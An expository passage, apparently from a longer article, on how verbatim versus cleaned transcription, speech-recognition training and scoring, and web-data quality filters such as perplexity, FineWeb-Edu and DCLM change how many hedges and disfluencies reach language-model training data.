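The parliamentary comparisons cover small samples of an unusual kind of speech. Bonsignori and Filmer's 79 sessions yielded about nine hours of talk by four politicians. Members of Parliament often speak from notes, follow strict rules about how to address each other and have political reasons to sound sure. Hansard reporters can also consult colleagues when they are unsure how to treat an "I think", but a freelance transcriber working alone may not be able to. So neither 3% nor 18% is a good estimate of how much a transcriber would cut from an interview or a podcast. Unprepared talk contains more disfluencies, so clean transcription would probably remove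 more of it.

Cuts can have more serious consequences outside parliament. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the forensic linguist Kate Haworth described how police interviews are used in criminal trials. The police prepare a written record of the taped interview for the prosecution's file. Courts usually start from this record instead of the recording, and somebody reads it aloud. When asked why, Haworth said she did not know.

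When someone reads a transcript aloud, their own pauses and intonation replace the speaker's. Suppose a suspect is silent for five seconds before saying "I was at home", and the transcript shows only the words. The jury may hear a prompt, fluent answer. Listeners in Brennan and Williams's quiz experiment trusted quick answers more than slow ones. Jurors have much more evidence to weigh than those listeners did, but the suspect's answer could well sound surer in court than it did in the interview room.

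## What speech recognition leaves out, and where its transcripts end up

Speech-recognition software learns what to write from recordings paired with transcripts, not from a style guide. Training adjusts it until its output resembles those transcripts, so if the transcribers left out "um", the software will usually leave it out too, however clearly the speaker said it.

Whisper, a widely used recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio with existing transcripts from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it to predict the raw text of those transcripts, with hardly any standardisation, as they describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. They tried to exclude transcripts that other recognisers had produced, using clues such as text entirely in capitals. People presumably wrote most of the remaining transcripts, in whatever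 style each transcriber chose.

### Two styles in one training set

Some collections do require verbatim transcripts. The guidelines in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a project covering more than 1,600 languages, tell transcribers to write down all disfluencies and noises. The guidelines in *VAANI* (2026), which records speech across India, tell them to keep "I was in my office, no sorry, home" as spoken. Other collections mix verbatim and edited transcripts. *Reverb* (Bhandari, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the transcription company Rev trained its recogniser on 120,000 hours of speech with verbatim transcripts and 80,000 hours with transcripts that people had lightly edited for readability.

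Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, tested what a recogniser learns from such a mixture. They trained copies of a medium-sized Whisper model on English data and varied the share of verbatim transcripts from 0 to 100%, with intended transcripts making up the rest. Half the models received no information about style, while the others received a tag with each recording indicating whether its transcript was verbatim or intended. They scored each model with F1, which is high only if the model transcribes most of the speaker's disfluencies and adds few that the speaker didn't produce.

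When between 15% and 85% of the training transcripts were verbatim, the models trained without tags inconsistently wrote down some disfluencies and omitted others, and the user had no way to choose. With tags, F1 stayed around 80% at every mixture. The difference was largest when verbatim transcripts were scarce. At 10% verbatim, the untagged model scored only 2%. The pattern was the same for German speech, although this experiment used no German training data.

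The exact limits of 15% and 85% may not hold elsewhere, since each model went through its data only once and the English test recordings came from a single speaker reading out conversations. But if a machine-made transcript contains one "um", the speaker may have said it once or ten times, so researchers studying doubt can't learn much about how hesitant a speaker was by counting the "um"s that remain.

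Whisper itself shows signs of this conflict between styles. It can produce several candidate transcripts of the same recording. When Wagner and colleagues generated ten candidates for disfluent speech from meetings, the two least alike typically differed by about 15% of their characters. For clean readings from audiobooks, the typical difference was zero.

Training on verbatim transcripts can make speech recognition software better at transcribing disfluent speech. Romana and colleagues tested a small version of Whisper on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. Before any further training, it got 71% of disfluent words wrong, which usually meant it had omitted them, but only 5% of other words. After further training on verbatim Switchboard transcripts, the rates fell to 16% and 3%.

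Keeping hesitations in training transcripts need not make a speech recogniser less accurate. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems*, trained Whisper further on recordings of people speaking a second language. The error rate was 6.2% when they removed hesitations from the transcripts and 5.5% when they spelled out the hesitation sounds.

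Omissions can also pass from one recogniser to the next. Wagner and colleagues note that large multilingual speech collections often take their transcripts from existing recognisers, which were themselves trained on mixed styles. A recogniser trained on such a collection picks up the earlier ones' transcription patterns, including what they leave out.

### Disfluencies that the software detects but does not write

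A speech recogniser could omit "um" because it fails to detect the sound or because it has learned not to write it. *UMAI* (Kim, 2026) found that Qwen3-ASR, a recent recogniser, omits it mainly for the second reason. Like a language model, Qwen3-ASR assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally writes the most likely one. At 559 places where speakers in recorded meetings had said "uh" or "um", the filled pause usually ranked second or third, and the top-ranked token was usually the word spoken next.

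The recogniser processes each token through 28 layers, and Kim examined the ranking after each one. In the cases where a word followed the filled pause, the pause ranked above that word 81% of the time at the seventeenth layer and 29% at the last. On a separate set of meetings, the recogniser wrote 6.6% of the filled pauses. Kim built an add-on that uses the intermediate values to insert missing pauses without changing any recognised word. The add-on raised the share of filled pauses written to 74.0% and increased processing time by 14%.

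Wagner and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained only the new tags and symbols and left all of Whisper's existing parameters unchanged. F1 for disfluencies rose from 12% to 53% in English and from 10% to 79% in German. Developers could therefore recover many filled pauses, but only if they still have the recordings.

Kim's method could not restore repetitions, which the recogniser had reduced to a single instance, or words that speakers broke off. The recogniser had already chosen a complete word at the first token of the broken-off one, and one of Kim's examples is "probably". Automatic transcription could therefore add a hedge where a speaker began to say "probably" and then abandoned it for something firmer.

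### What error rates count

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. It compares the output with a reference transcript and counts the words that the recogniser replaced (*S*, for substitutions), left out (*D*, deletions) or added (*I*, insertions). With *H* for the words it got right, the formula is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{S + D + H}$$

The denominator of WER is the number of words in the reference. The invented speaker from the first section said "I, um, I think it was 1987, no, sorry, 1989, but I'm not certain", which is fourteen words. If a recogniser writes "I think it was 1989, but I'm not certain", it has made five deletions against a verbatim reference, so its WER is 5/14, or 36%. Against an intended reference, its WER is zero. If it also dropped "I think", its WER against the verbatim reference would be 7/14, or 50%. WER counts each lost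 word equally, whether it was an "um" or part of a hedge such as "I think".

Radford and colleagues did not want to penalise Whisper for harmless differences in style, so they standardised the text before calculating WER. Among other changes, their procedure for English expands contractions, converts British spellings to American ones, and deletes anything in brackets. It also deletes "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um".

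This list of six items applies only to scoring, and the transcript that a user receives does not go through it. Whisper usually omits "um" because of the transcripts it learned from. Scoring ignores "um", so developers can't improve the reported accuracy by restoring it. None of the six items is a hedge like "probably", and dropping "probably" still counts as an error. However, the code for the procedure is public, and anyone who ran it over transcripts before adding them to a training collection would delete the six items from the training text.

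Wagner and colleagues measured how much of the reported error comes from transcription style. They prepared a verbatim and an intended reference for the same recordings, taken from TED-LIUM (TED talks) and AMI (meetings). A language model produced the intended versions by removing fillers and word fragments, reducing repetitions and false starts to their final wording, and reformatting numbers. The two references differed by 3.7% WER for the talks and 12.1% for the meetings, although neither contained a recognition error.

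Speakers rehearse TED talks, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. The 3.7% also underestimates what a verbatim transcript would lose, because the TED-LIUM transcripts already omit filled pauses and broken-off words.

The researchers then divided Whisper's WER into content loss, which they defined as the share of words in the intended reference that were missing from the output, and style, which accounted for the rest. On TED-LIUM, Whisper's WER was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference, but its content loss was 3.8% with either one. On AMI, about 60% of its reported WER came from differences in style. That share may be somewhat too high, since it would also include words that Whisper invented.

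The intended references should still contain the speakers' hedges, because the language model was not required to strip them, so a missing "perhaps" counts as content loss. If Whisper missed hedges as often as other words, it would have lost about 4% of them in the TED talks. This is a guess based on an average, since Wagner and colleagues did not count hedges separately.

### Adjustable transcripts and a test on learners

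Rev's mixture is 60% verbatim, which is within the range where Wagner and colleagues found unstable behaviour. Rev avoids the problem by giving its recogniser, Reverb, a style setting that users can adjust anywhere from fully verbatim to fully non-verbatim. Bhandari and colleagues illustrate the setting with a sentence from a podcast, in which the middle, "and understand which ones", stays the same at each setting but the beginning and end change.

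| Setting | Beginning | End | Words in whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "and and if you if you try" | "there are you it's it's a it's a long list" | 21 |
| Half-verbatim | "and if you if you try" | "there are you it's a long list" | 17 |
| Non-verbatim | "and if you try" | "there are it's a long list" | 14 |

The non-verbatim setting removes a third of the words without making the claim firmer. Most of the deleted words are repetitions, except the "you" after "there are", which began something the speaker never finished. Rev found that readers preferred the half-verbatim style for captions, so even a company that can supply every word has a commercial reason to leave some out.

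McGuire compared five recognisers on 26 minutes of unscripted English from 22 learners, who told a story about two strangers mixing up their suitcases. The recordings contained 157 filled pauses, 40 repetitions and 54 revisions. With default settings, Whisper's transcripts contained 2.5% as many filled pauses as the recordings. The table gives results after McGuire asked each system to keep disfluencies. A revision score of 1 means the system transcribed revisions perfectly.

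| System | Filled pauses written, as a share of those spoken | Repetitions kept | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 98.7% | 22.5% | 0.61 |
| Deepgram | 71.3% | 77.5% | 0.81 |
| RevAI | 96.8% | 80.0% | 0.81 |
| Speechmatics | 84.1% | 65.0% | 0.77 |
| Whisper | 40.8% | 62.5% | 0.81 |

AssemblyAI wrote almost as many filled pauses as the speakers produced but dropped most of their repetitions, so a setting labelled "disfluencies" does not guarantee a verbatim transcript. The first column also makes some systems look more accurate than they are, because it counts filled pauses they inserted where the speaker said none.

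Whisper has no such setting, so McGuire gave it a prompt containing "um" and "uh". Early versions of the prompt caused it to invent text. Whisper added a YouTube-style ending to one learner's story, beginning "and i think that's it for this video". The learner had said nothing like this, so the "I think" came from the software.

### What happens to hedges

Most definitions of disfluency don't include hedges. The labels that Romana and colleagues used for Switchboard have no category for "sort of" or "I think", so these phrases count as disfluent only when they are part of a phrase the speaker abandoned.

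"I mean" and "you know" are less likely to survive transcription. An intended transcript omits the editing phase, so the invented example "on Monday, I mean Tuesday" loses both "Monday" and "I mean". Here "I mean" marks a correction and doesn't weaken the claim about Tuesday, so losing the speaker's first answer matters more than losing the phrase. Some schemes also treat discourse markers as removable. These are words that organise talk, and linguists often include "you know" among them. Wagner and colleagues mention a collection based on Switchboard that covers discourse markers and supplies transcripts with three levels of disfluency removal.

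Bhandari and colleagues list "you know", "kind of", "sort of" and "like" among the expressions that a verbatim transcript keeps. In their comparison, other recognisers generally keep these four too, but drop filled pauses, repeated words and repeated phrases. Rev's non-verbatim setting removes "unnecessary phrases", which, judging by the comparison, may include "kind of" and "sort of". An ordinary recogniser may therefore preserve more hedges than a human transcriber told to tidy the transcript.

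McGuire prints one learner's story in full, as spoken and as Whisper transcribed it by default. Whisper dropped all 14 filled pauses but kept two of the three instances of "I think", one of the three instances of "I mean", and the hedge in "they seem to have a headache". It dropped the other "I think" where the learner corrected a wrong word, transcribing "the same carrier i think i mean the suitcase i think" as "the same suitcase i think".

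The recogniser dropped one of the two hedges in that passage along with the rejected word it was attached to, which left the final claim as hedged as before. One speaker is too little evidence to estimate a rate, but a recogniser that targeted hedges would probably have removed all of them.

Whisper made a more consequential omission in the same story. The learner said "the many cars uh not not so many cars on the road", and Whisper kept only "not so many cars on the road", so the transcript doesn't show that the learner reversed a claim mid-sentence.

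### How transcripts enter training collections

The style in which speech reaches a language model depends on who or what transcribed it. *The Pile*, an early public collection for training language models, included several kinds of transcript. According to *The Pile* (2021), subtitles from OpenSubtitles made up 1.55% of the text after weighting, and European Parliament proceedings from EuroParl made up 0.73%. Each pass through the collection included the subtitles one and a half times and the proceedings twice.

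Film and television subtitles mostly record scripted dialogue, so any "um" in them is usually a writer's or an actor's choice, and subtitlers shorten lines to fit the screen. Editors tidied the European Parliament's spoken proceedings and removed some instances of "I think". *The Pile* also contains YouTube subtitles, whose style depends on who captioned each video.

The Common Pile, a newer collection of openly licensed text, relies on automatic transcription. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes using Whisper to transcribe over 1.1 million videos, or more than 470,000 hours, from a selection of more than 2,000 YouTube channels. If Whisper behaved as it did in McGuire's test, these transcripts contain few filled pauses but most of the speakers' hedges. Some developers then tidy their transcripts with a language model, a form of rewriting that can change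 much more.

The Common Pile also includes British Hansard, with House of Commons debates from 1918 onwards and House of Lords proceedings from 1999. Human reporters edited those speeches and considered each "I think" before deleting it. The collection therefore combines speech that people cleaned with some care and speech that software cleaned without considering its meaning. Kandpal and colleagues left out YouTube Commons, another collection of video transcripts, because they could not be confident about its licensing.

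The transcribed videos are a small part of the Common Pile. At 150 words a minute, their 470,000 hours come to about 4.2 billion words. At roughly five and a half bytes a word, that is 23 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the collection's 7.6 terabytes. The share in a finished model's training data could be different, because Kandpal and colleagues filtered and reweighted the sources before training. A developer who transcribed a million hours of video would have about 9 billion words, or 0.9% of a trillion-word collection.

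### An upper bound on the effect

These shares limit how much transcription can change the amount of hedging in a training collection. Let *t* be the share of the collection that consists of transcribed speech, measured before cleaning. Let *k* be how many times more frequent hedges are in speech than in the rest of the text, and let *q* be the share of spoken hedges that transcription removes. For every hedge that the rest of the collection would contain if it were the same size as the whole, speech contributes *tk* and other text contributes 1 − *t*. The proportional fall in the number of hedges is then

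$$\text{fall} = q \times \frac{tk}{tk + (1 - t)}$$

The value of *k* is uncertain. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) notes that speech can contain more hedging than writing but gives no ratio usable here. The table assumes that hedges are three times as frequent in speech as in writing. For the share of transcripts, its rows use the estimate for the Common Pile's videos, the 2.5% share of audio transcripts in one web corpus, and a deliberately high 5%.

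| Transcribed share of the collection | Fall if every spoken hedge disappears | Fall if one in three disappears | Fall if 12.1% disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2.5% | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

The first column of results shows the upper bound for each share, under the assumption about *k*. No recogniser in these studies comes near that bound, since none deletes every hedge. The middle column uses the loss of "I think" in McGuire's one printed example. The last column uses the difference between verbatim and intended transcripts of meetings as a ceiling, assuming that transcribers and software delete hedges less readily than words in general. That ceiling could be too low if unsure speakers tend to hedge and correct themselves at the same time, as the learner did. Even so, for a collection with 2.5% transcripts, the likely fall is around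 1% or 2%, which would be hard to detect in a model's output.

Adding transcripts to a collection may raise the overall frequency of hedges, even after cleaning. If hedges are three times as frequent in speech as in writing and cleaning removes a third of them, the transcripts still contain about twice as many hedges per word as the other text. A developer who wanted a model to see more expressions of doubt would therefore do better to include such transcripts.

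The bound does not apply to filled pauses. "Um" is far more common in speech than in writing, so *k* is very large and the formula approaches *q*. A recogniser that omits nearly all filled pauses can therefore remove most of them from a training collection, even when transcripts are a tiny part of it. A model would then have few examples from which to learn that people who say "um" before an answer tend to be less sure of it.

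The calculation also averages over the whole collection. When a model writes an interview or a podcast script, it may rely especially on the transcripts in its training data, and encyclopedia articles and computer code would not then dilute the loss of hesitations and corrections. The effect on a model's imitation of speech could therefore be much larger than the effect on its ordinary answers.

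## How quality filters score text, and when that removes hedges

Most training collections contain far more text from web pages than from transcripts, so quality filters could change the amount of hedging more than transcription does. The filters' effect depends on whether they score hedged pages differently from unhedged ones.

Developers do not choose these filters for their effect on hedging. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of preparing web text by training more than 70 small models and scoring them on eight tests of common sense and knowledge. None of the tests measures how a model expresses doubt.

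### Rules about lines and punctuation

The simplest filters use rules about a page's layout to remove menus, advertisements and lists of keywords. Some of these rules could also remove text that resembles speech.

C4, an early web collection whose rules later developers often borrowed, drops every line that does not end in a full stop or similar mark. In an invented chat log, this rule would drop "yeah i think so" and keep "The meeting starts at nine." Because it works line by line, it can remove a hedge from a page that is otherwise kept, which most filters cannot do. When Penedo and colleagues tried the rule while building FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens, it removed about 30% of the text, which they considered too much. They instead dropped whole pages where no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10%.

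FineWeb also drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. An interview transcript with one short answer per line could fail this test, since "Maybe. I'd have to check." has 25 characters. The same answers would pass if the website ran them together into paragraphs. Another rule drops pages where duplicated lines make up at least a tenth of the characters. That could remove a transcript in which "(laughter)" or "I don't know" is often repeated on its own line.

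None of these rules checks for hedges. An essay full of "perhaps" passes all of them if its author wrote in ordinary paragraphs. The rules can reduce hedging only by removing casual conversation, which people often lay out differently from essays and in which they may also hedge more.

### Perplexity and a model of Wikipedia

A perplexity filter uses a small reference language model to measure how predictable a page is. For a text of *N* words, perplexity is

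$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}$$

where $p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the reference model gives to word *i* after the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A low value means that the page resembles the text the reference model learned from. In practice the software counts tokens instead of whole words.

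*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that many later projects copied. Its reference model is a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the four tokens before it by counting how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. When the full sequence is rare or absent, the model relies on shorter ones. The software calculates the perplexity of each paragraph and sorts the pages in each language into three equal parts, called the head, the middle and the tail. The head is most like Wikipedia.

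The toy example below shows how a hedge changes the score. Each sentence opens differently and ends with "bridge opened in 1932". Those four words have probabilities of 0.001, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.002 in every sentence. All the numbers are invented, but they reflect how rarely sentences in an encyclopedia begin with "I".

| Opening | Probability of each word in the opening | Words in whole sentence | Perplexity |
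|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.1 | 5 | 55 |
| "I think the" | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 7 | 91 |
| "It is thought that the" | 0.05, 0.2, 0.002, 0.5, 0.2 | 9 | 31 |

For the plain sentence, the five probabilities multiply to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and raising that to the power −1/5 gives a perplexity of 55. Adding "I think" raises the perplexity to 91, so the sentence looks less like Wikipedia. Adding "It is thought that" instead lowers the perplexity to 31, although this phrase is also a hedge.

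An added phrase raises perplexity only if its words are harder to predict, on average, than the rest of the sentence. Adding "I think" makes the toy sentence 100,000 times less probable, a factor of about 316 for each of its two words, which is far above the 55 for the rest of the sentence. Adding "It is thought that" makes the sentence 50,000 times less probable, but that is a factor of only about 15 for each of its four words, which is below 55. A filter based on Wikipedia therefore penalises hedges that are rare in Wikipedia and may reward ones that are common there.

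A single hedge hardly affects the score of a long page. Inserting one equally improbable "I think" into a 500-word page with a perplexity of 54.9 raises the perplexity to 55.3. A page full of personal opinions would score much worse, but mainly because "I think" tends to appear alongside features such as slang, missing words and constant use of the first person.

Wenzek and colleagues observed this effect of register. Some valid text, including "blog comments with spoken-like text", ended up in the tail because its vocabulary differed greatly from Wikipedia's. They did not delete any pages by score, since some could be useful for particular purposes. According to Penedo and colleagues, the CC-100 collection used the same software but kept only text with low perplexity.

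### Other reference models

Replacing Wikipedia with different reference text changes which hedges look unusual. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a perplexity filter whose reference model is trained on the web collection itself. The filter discards the pages whose perplexity is furthest from the median in either direction. "I think" is common on the web, so it would probably count against a page less than it would under a Wikipedia model. This filter could also drop text for being too predictable, whereas a Wikipedia filter would put such text in the head, the group with the lowest perplexity.

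Seo and colleagues propose a filter that needs less computation and ignores word order. It measures how common each token on a page is, calculates the average and spread of those values, and discards pages far from the median on either measure. "I" and "think" are both common words, so a few uses of "I think" would be unlikely to make a page an outlier. The filter mostly removes pages made up of symbols, foreign text or lists of nouns.

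A filter can also penalise casual writing directly. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, trained one n-gram model on academic papers and textbooks and another on tweets and spam. They combined the two perplexities into one score:

$$\text{score} = 0.7\,z_{\text{good}} - 0.3\,z_{\text{bad}}$$

Here *z* is a page's perplexity under each model, in standard deviations above or below the average. Lower scores are better, so a page scores badly if it is unlike the papers and textbooks or closely resembles the tweets and spam. A phrase that is common in tweets and rare in textbooks, as "I think" may well be, counts against a page under both models.

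But casual writing contains boosters as well as hedges, so removing it can remove expressions of certainty as well as doubt. Kim and colleagues print part of a conversational page that their combined filter removed and the "good" model alone would have kept. The passage contains "Of course" and "really" but no hedge. One passage is not enough to show which way the filter changes stance overall.

They also found that the 30% of pages most like Wikipedia, as measured by perplexity, contained only 55% of the pages that FineWeb's educational classifier scored at 2.5 or more. A random 30% would have contained about 30% of them. A perplexity filter and a classifier can therefore give different results for a large share of pages, even when their developers describe both as selecting for quality.

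### FineWeb-Edu and its school-level ratings

A classifier filter scores a page with a model trained to recognise text that a person or another model has labelled as good. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of pages from FineWeb. To make it, Penedo and colleagues first used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate the educational value of 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. Rating every page this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings.

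The smaller model converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression turns the embedding into a score. The researchers trained the regression on 410,000 of Llama's ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. It separated pages rated 3 or more from the rest with an F1 score of 82%, so its results match Llama's well but not perfectly.

They then scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to the nearest whole number and kept pages with a 3 or higher. A page with an unrounded score of 2.6 therefore passes. This filter kept 1.3 trillion of the collection's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

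Llama's scoring instructions do not mention certainty. Text earns points one at a time, first for basic relevance to education, then for closer relevance, suitability for school use, a clear and consistent style, and finally outstanding teaching value. The instructions associate low scores with disorganised, incoherent writing. An invented lesson that says "Scientists think an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs" should lose no points for its two hedges. An invented forum post that says "not sure but maybe an asteroid??" would score badly, mostly because it teaches little.

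The intended reader may matter more than the style. Penedo and colleagues instructed Llama to judge pages by their value for primary and grade school, to stop it from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Researchers often hedge their conclusions with phrases like "these results suggest", whereas a school lesson may state the same conclusion as a fact. The classifier could therefore favour the less hedged account of a scientific subject.

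Text selected by FineWeb-Edu's filter may contain fewer hedges like "I think" but more like "suggest" and "may", if the pages it selects include research papers. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) applied several filters to the same web collection and listed the sites that supplied the most text after each one. Wikipedia made up 0.36% of a random sample and 0.85% of FineWeb-Edu's selection. FineWeb-Edu's top sites also include MDPI, a publisher of academic journals, and a US government site that hosts biomedical papers, neither of which is among the top sites in the random sample.

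A classifier could also respond to style separately from content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines this possibility by automatically rephrasing web pages. This works better than comparing different pages, because each rephrased page has an original on the same subject. However, the rephrasing introduces errors, and the study describes its figures as approximate. A similar experiment on hedging would need to add or remove only the hedges, because a full rewrite could change the score for other reasons.

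### DCLM's weights for words and word pairs

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a widely used alternative, usually called the DCLM classifier. It uses fastText, a simple program for sorting text into categories. They trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages, then used it to keep the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples.

Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly generated by language models. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the researchers took the answer with the most votes, provided it had a score of at least 5 and the discussion had at least three comments.

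FastText learns a weight for each word and for each pair of neighbouring words. A positive weight means that the word or pair was more typical of the good examples, and a negative weight means that it was more typical of random pages. The score is

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j$$

where *n* is the number of words and pairs on the page and $v_j$ is the weight of each. The invented sentence "I am not certain" has four words and three pairs: "I am", "am not" and "not certain". As *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) explains, adding such sequences captures some of the local word order. The pair "not certain" can therefore have a different weight from "certain", a distinction that simple lists of hedges and boosters often miss.

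*Predictive Data Selection* lists the weights that DCLM's classifier learned for individual words. The highest include "Why" (672), "Answer:" (620) and "Additionally," (600), and the lowest include "Comment" (−466), "Posted" (−450) and "Re:" (−310). A 500-word page has about 1,000 words and word pairs, so by the formula a single "Why" adds about 0.67 to *m* and nearly doubles the odds that the page counts as good.

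No ordinary hedge, such as "maybe" or "perhaps", has one of the 15 highest or 50 lowest weights. The 50 lowest include "Although" (−203), which often introduces a qualification but does not itself express doubt. The 15 highest include "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they add to or correct an earlier post. The classifier may therefore favour some pages where people visibly changed what they had said, although an edit can also be a note of thanks.

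The weight of "I think" is harder to find because fastText saves memory by making word pairs share storage, so the analysis in *Predictive Data Selection* could not trace individual pairs. But the classifier is public, so anyone could score thousands of pages with and without the phrase. This would measure the phrase's direct effect on the score, but not the larger effect of selecting one register over another.

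The weight for "I think" depends on whether the phrase is more common in the good examples than in random web pages. Reddit's conversational tone does not guarantee a positive weight, because random web pages also include blogs and comments, and Reddit users may vote for explanations that sound sure. Half of the good examples come from instruction data rather than Reddit, so the weight also depends on how often those answers hedge, which researchers have to count separately.

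### Opposite pulls from different reference texts

Wikipedia has its own conventions for expressing doubt. Under its style guide, editors should avoid vague attributions such as "some people say" and "it is believed", and name who holds the view. Under its neutrality policy, they should not present opinions or seriously disputed claims as facts. An editor following both might write "According to one biographer, the letter was a forgery." This sentence is more guarded than "The letter was a forgery", but none of its words would appear on a typical list of hedges.

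An n-gram model learns from what editors wrote, including sentences that break the style guide, so "it is thought that" can still have a low perplexity. "I think" should have a high perplexity, because encyclopedia articles rarely use the first person outside quotations.

The positive examples for DCLM's classifier come from question-and-answer text "rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose", according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The sites it selects fit that description. In *Predictive Data Selection*'s comparison, Reddit supplied 0.53% of the text that DCLM's classifier kept, but no more than 0.06% of the random sample. Forums about physics, mathematics and programming were also near the top. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) likewise found that DCLM captures "more diverse, conversational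 styles", while FineWeb-Edu favours educational material.

The table sets out what these differences suggest. The last two columns are predictions from the reference texts and instructions, not measured effects.

| Filter | What counts as good text | Hedges that may become rarer | Hedges that may become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Encyclopedia articles | "I think", "not sure" | "It is thought that", "may have" |
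| Perplexity under a good and a bad model | Papers and textbooks, as opposed to tweets and spam | "I think", "maybe" | "These results suggest" |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that Llama rated useful for schools | "I think", "not sure" | "Scientists think" |
| DCLM | Generated answers and popular Reddit explanations | Hedges in blog comments | Hedges in answers on forums |

If these predictions are right, filtering would change which kinds of hedges remain as well as how many. A model trained on fewer personal hedges and more impersonal ones might write "It is thought that" where a person would say "I think". A study that counted only one of these phrases could report a large loss or a large gain in hedging from the same filter, depending on which one it counted.

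Developers have moved away from Wikipedia as the model of good text for reasons unrelated to stance. Li and colleagues trained fastText classifiers on several sets of examples of good text and kept the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, language models trained on the selected pages scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they came from OpenHermes and Reddit. Developers who choose filters by these scores will end up with more question-and-answer text, regardless of how that affects hedging.

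### The condition for a change in hedging

A short formula gives the size of any change in hedging. Suppose that a share *s* of the documents on some subject contain hedges. The filter keeps a fraction *h* of the hedged documents and a fraction *p* of the plain ones. Out of every document on the subject, it keeps *sh* that are hedged and (1 − *s*)*p* that are plain, so the new share of hedged documents is

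$$s' = \frac{sh}{sh + (1 - s)p}$$

If 200 of 1,000 documents contain hedges, and a filter keeps 8% of those and 12% of the rest, 16 hedged and 96 plain documents remain. The hedged share falls from 20% to 16/112, or 14.3%.

Dividing the hedged documents by the plain ones makes the condition clearer:

$$\frac{s'}{1 - s'} = \frac{s}{1 - s} \times \frac{h}{p}$$

Only the ratio *h*/*p* matters, and a ratio of 1 leaves the hedged share unchanged. A lenient filter that keeps 60% of hedged documents and 90% of plain ones also reduces the hedged share to 14.3%, because 60/90 equals 8/12. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that an imitation of the rules behind RefinedWeb, a well-known web collection, left only 13% of the original text. Even a filter that severe would not change the hedged share if it kept hedged and plain documents at the same rate.

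The filter's strictness does matter if hedged documents score slightly lower on average. Suppose the scores of hedged and unhedged documents follow bell curves with the same spread, but hedged documents average 0.23 standard deviations lower. The table shows how the share of hedged documents, initially 20%, changes as the developer raises the cut-off.

| Plain documents kept | Hedged documents kept | Hedged share afterwards |
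|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.9% | 17.0% |
| 12% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 11.7% |

The gap of 0.23 standard deviations is small, and the two sets of scores would overlap almost entirely. A strict cut-off magnifies the gap's effect because only the highest-scoring documents in each set survive. The cut-off would instead make hedging more common if hedged documents scored slightly higher, as they might under DCLM's classifier.

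The formula refers to documents on one subject because a filter can also change the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu favours education and history over entertainment and travel, according to Penedo and colleagues. If historians hedge more than travel writers, hedging could rise in the whole collection while it falls within every subject. A model trained on the filtered text would then learn about history from less hedged writing.

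Document length can also distort comparisons of hedging. *Predictive Data Selection* reports that the pages FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept averaged about 5,100 characters, while those DCLM's classifier kept averaged about 2,500. A longer page has more chances to contain at least one hedge, so counting hedged pages could make hedging seem more common in FineWeb-Edu's selection even if hedges were equally frequent per word in both. Counting hedges per thousand words avoids this problem.

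### Combining the filters in 2026

Both classifiers were still in use in 2026. Many developers keep their filters secret, so the evidence comes from projects that describe theirs. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) trained a small language model on pages that DCLM's filter had selected. Grigorev scored these pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and kept those above 2.75 for the first stage of training and above 3.2 for the second.

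Each filter has a ratio, which is how often it keeps hedged pages compared with plain ones. When a developer applies two filters in a row, their ratios multiply, as long as the second ratio is for pages that passed the first filter. Suppose, using invented ratios, that DCLM's filter keeps hedged pages one and a half times as often as plain ones, and FineWeb-Edu's keeps them two-thirds as often. If 20% of the pages are hedged at the start, DCLM's filter alone would raise that share to 27.3%, FineWeb-Edu's alone would lower it to 14.3%, and the two together would leave it at 20%.

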